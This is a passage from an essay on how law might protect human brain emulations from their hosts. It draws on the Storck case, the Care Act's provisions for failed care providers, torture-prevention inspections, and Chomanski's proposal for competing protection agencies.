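In Storck's case, the German appeal court held that she had agreed to her treatment through an implied contract, and that her escape attempts did not end it because her illness had caused them. Failing that, it thought her father had made a contract for her benefit. The European judges called the finding of consent arbitrary. She had plainly objected, and if the drugs had left her unable to decide, she couldn't have made a contract either. Because she was an adult, her father's contract could not authorise anyone to hold her against her will.

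Online services often treat continued use as acceptance of their latest terms. An emulation can't stop using its host without ceasing to run, so under such terms its continued existence would count as agreement to whatever the host wrote. A court should give such agreement no weight, by analogy with Storck's implied contract.

Consent can still matter. When Storck returned to the same clinic in 1981, the Court found no violation. She knew the clinic, went voluntarily, didn't try to escape and later conceded that she had agreed to some extent. If an emulation spends a year with another host and then chooses to come back, that choice also deserves respect.

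The law should also let emulations buy a cheaper service. A customer might sensibly accept two backups instead of five, or a slower speed, in return for a lower fee. These choices change what the host has to provide. A negligence waiver is different because it would excuse the host for carelessly failing to provide what was agreed, and the customer can't judge that risk in advance.

### When the host goes bankrupt

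A duty gives people little protection if the company that owes it has closed. Southern Cross, a British company whose care homes housed about 31,000 people, collapsed in 2011. Other operators took over the homes, but the government decided that it shouldn't have to rely on luck to find replacements.

Under section 48 of the Care Act 2014, if a registered care provider in England can't continue because its business has failed, the local council must meet the needs the provider was meeting, for as long as the council thinks necessary. It must do so even for people who had arranged and paid for their own care, though it may charge them. The Act also requires the national regulator to monitor the finances of providers that would be hard to replace and to warn councils if one is likely to fail.

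Much of this would transfer to emulations. A public body could have a duty to preserve every emulation held by a failed host and to find each one a new host. The regulator should pay most attention to hosts with unusual hardware or file formats, because nobody else could quickly take over their emulations.

The public body would have more time than a council, because a frail resident needs breakfast the next morning, whereas an emulation can be stored safely for a month while somebody finds a machine. Its task would be harder in other ways. A council can hire carers who know how to help somebody dress, but the public body couldn't run the emulation without the decryption keys and the right software. Hosts should therefore deposit both with an independent body in advance and keep the deposit up to date.

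The council's duty is also temporary, and an emulation might need a host for centuries. A fund that creators paid into before launch would help, but somebody would have to decide how long the public should pay for an emulation whose money had run out. The cheapest option would be to pause the emulation with no restart date, which might amount to letting the person die.

Ordinary insolvency law could cause a worse problem, because a liquidator has to raise money for a failed company's creditors, and a file containing a skilled engineer's mind might be the most valuable thing the company had. The law should explicitly exclude an emulation's files from a host's assets. The liquidator could sell the servers, but only after the people on them had moved.

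### Inspectors who can arrive unannounced

The best-developed international model for regular supervision is the *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002), which came into force in 2006. A UN subcommittee visits the countries that have joined, and each of those countries must also set up its own independent inspection body, called a national preventive mechanism. Both bodies can choose which places to visit and whom to interview, speak to detainees without witnesses, and see records of detainees' treatment. Nobody may punish a detainee for talking to them. They can recommend changes but can't order any.

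The Protocol covers public and private custody, but only where an authority doesn't permit the person to leave at will. If courts decide that hosting is not detention, the Protocol's inspectors would have no right to enter a data centre. National law would have to give them that right wherever an emulation is running.

Carver and Handley (2016), in *Does Torture Prevention Work?*, tested whether measures like these reduce torture. They studied 16 countries, including Turkey, Peru, Indonesia and the United Kingdom, over the 30 years to 2014. Researchers recorded which safeguards on detention, prosecution, monitoring and complaints each country had in law and which it followed in practice. Carver and Handley also scored torture in each country by how frequent, widespread and severe it was. They then analyzed statistically which safeguards were associated with lower scores, allowing for political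 conditions such as democracy and armed conflict.

| Safeguard | Link with less torture | Nearest equivalent for emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Good detention practice, such as no secret detention and early access to family, a lawyer and a doctor | Strongest | A register of every running instance, and an outside contact from the moment of launch |
| Prosecuting torturers | Clear | Criminal charges against engineers and managers |
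| Independent visits | Smaller but measurable | Unannounced inspections and private interviews |
| Bodies that hear complaints | None they could measure | An ombudsman for emulations |

They also found that practice mattered more than law. A right to see a lawyer did little for detainees if the police ignored it.

These results are correlations, and the cause could partly run the other way, since a government that has decided to stop torturing people has less reason to keep lawyers out. Sixteen countries is also a small sample. The Protocol was in force for only the last eight or so years of the period, so the finding on visits mostly concerns other monitors. Still, this is far better evidence than anyone has about emulations, and it suggests putting the most effort into the register, since inspectors can't visit an instance that nobody knows exists.

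The result on complaints is discouraging, because an emulation's complaint would often be the only sign that something was wrong. The result may partly reflect how weak many complaints bodies were. But it would be unwise to rely on a system that acts only when an emulation asks for help, especially when the host can block the emulation's messages.

A private interview is also difficult to arrange, because the host could listen to one held on its own machines. The inspector could bring a computer, pause the emulation, move it to that computer for the interview and then return it. The host could still erase the emulation's memory of the interview by restoring an earlier snapshot, so the inspector should keep a record and ask about it at the next visit.

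### Owning the hardware

In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg suggests a safeguard that relies less on inspectors. Emulations would have strict privacy and "legal protection or ownership of the hardware on which they are running", because the hardware is in a sense their body. Encryption might also help if it let a computer run an emulation that the computer's owner could not read.

Ownership would help most in a bankruptcy, because creditors can't take a machine that the failed company never owned. Ownership would also turn some wrongs that the law doesn't yet recognise into familiar ones, since a host that switched off somebody else's computer would be interfering with their property.

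An emulation that owned its computer would still depend on the host's building and electricity, and would need the host's help to move the computer elsewhere. Ownership is also hard to apply in data centres, where one emulation may run on parts of 50 machines today and different ones tomorrow. And the emulation's file matters more than any machine, because someone could still copy the file and run the copy on a server the emulation didn't own.

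The other half of Sandberg's proposal, legal protection for the hardware, may therefore be more useful. A law could require a court's permission before anyone, including the owner, seizes, switches off or opens the machines on which a person is running. Tenants in many countries have some similar protection, because a landlord usually needs a court order to evict them.

Chomanski doubts that either half would work. Ordinary people would have to make and enforce these protections, and Sandberg wants the protections only because he thinks ordinary people can't be trusted with so much power over an emulation.

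### Paying for protection

Chomanski develops that doubt through a story about a genie. The genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects for a man called Balthasar, but the child will carry a device that lets him change its moods, intelligence and personality, or kill it, at any time. Accepting would be permissible if everybody always acted justly, but wrong if everybody enjoyed cruelty, and in that case no institution could help because cruel people would run it. Real people are mostly self-interested, so whether it is right to create emulations depends on institutions that give both hosts and regulators a self-interested reason to treat emulations well.

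Chomanski suggests that emulations could pay agencies to protect them. The agencies would compete for customers, so an emulation could leave one that neglected it. They would also have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, each of which might become a customer. Countries could compete in the same way if emulations were free to choose their citizenship and paid taxes in return for protection. Chomanski describes these proposals as schematic and leaves open which institutions would work best, though he is more hopeful about competition than about a single regulator.

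He openly assumes that emulations can earn an income. With the invented figures from earlier, running an emulation at normal speed costs £10 an hour, or £87,600 a year. If it works 2,000 hours a year, it has to earn £43.80 an hour to cover that before it can pay a protection agency. It could work longer hours or let its host pause it whenever it isn't working, but a good agency ought to worry about both.

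Wages may not stay high enough. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects cheap copying to drive emulations' wages down to roughly the cost of running them. If a firm can make a thousand copies of its best accountant, none of them can bargain for much. Some emulations, including those with damaged minds and those stored only as snapshots, would earn nothing, and they need protection more than a successful accountant does.

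An emulation also could not hire an agency if its host had blocked its messages, and a host that means harm would do this first. The scheme therefore protects an emulation only after somebody has secured its ability to speak to outsiders.

### Leaving, and being kept

Competition disciplines businesses because they lose the customers they treat badly. But a host that secretly kept a copy of a departing emulation would lose the emulation's fees and could still put the copy to work.

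An agency would also need some power over the host, since it might want to examine the servers, copy the logs or remove its client. If the host refused, the agency would have to go to court, and the court would need a law giving emulations a right to leave. The judges and bailiffs would be the same imperfect people whom Chomanski won't rely on to enforce Sandberg's proposal. Some theorists would let protection agencies use force themselves, but then a poor emulation would depend on whichever agency its host had paid.

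Choosing a country has a similar weakness, since hosts could move more easily than emulations. A shipowner can likewise register a ship in a country with lax rules and low taxes, and the sailors on board have little say. Chomanski himself raises the possibility of a "race to the bottom" in which countries weaken their definitions of abuse to attract research, and says he isn't sure how to prevent it.

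Shipping also suggests a partial remedy. Ports inspect foreign ships and can detain unsafe ones. Similarly, a country could bar a host from selling its emulations' work there unless the host accepted inspections. This wouldn't affect hosts that keep emulations for their own amusement, but it would affect most hosts that run them for profit.

### The evidence against a single regulator

Chomanski's case for competition rests largely on the poor record of central oversight. He gives several examples:

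- Several studies found that compulsory reporting of child abuse and investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing.
- Some scholars are very critical of the boards that review research on human subjects, and others say that nobody has workable criteria for judging them.
- The US Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals as well as the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and critics say that officials underenforce the rest of it.
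- If the state licensed the creators of emulations, as some philosophers would license parents, interest groups might capture the system.

The evidence on child protection is the most worrying, because those services look after people who can't leave. But studies of investigated families can easily miss parents who behave better because they might be investigated, and these studies don't show that children would be safer if the services closed. Joshua DeShaney's caseworker did nothing while his father beat him, and the natural lesson is that she should have acted.

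The evidence on review boards is weaker still. If nobody knows how to measure their success, that is no reason to think they fail. The Animal Welfare Act leaves out most laboratory animals, but this is little evidence of how well inspection works for the animals it covers. The omission is a good argument for writing a law that covers every emulation, with no exception for research.

Chomanski doesn't offer any evidence on the other side either. Nobody has tried letting people in total dependence choose among competing protectors and compared the results with those of a regulator. Private prisons compete for contracts, but governments choose among them and prisoners can't. By contrast, Carver and Handley's results suggest that some public safeguards reduce torture when officials apply them properly.

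His point about self-interest still holds. A monopoly regulator might become friendly with the few hosts it deals with, and voters probably wouldn't notice, as he says, because most know little about any policy. Emulations would be better off with several protectors that had reason to expose one another's failures.

A legislature could fund independent agencies to protect emulations through a levy on every host, without relying on emulations' wages. Each emulation could choose its own agency, which would have a legal right to inspect the servers, interview its clients and ask a court to move them. A public regulator would keep the register of instances, license the agencies, and assign one to any emulation that couldn't choose. Agencies should receive more for clients who are damaged or never get in touch, because otherwise they would compete for those who needed the least help.
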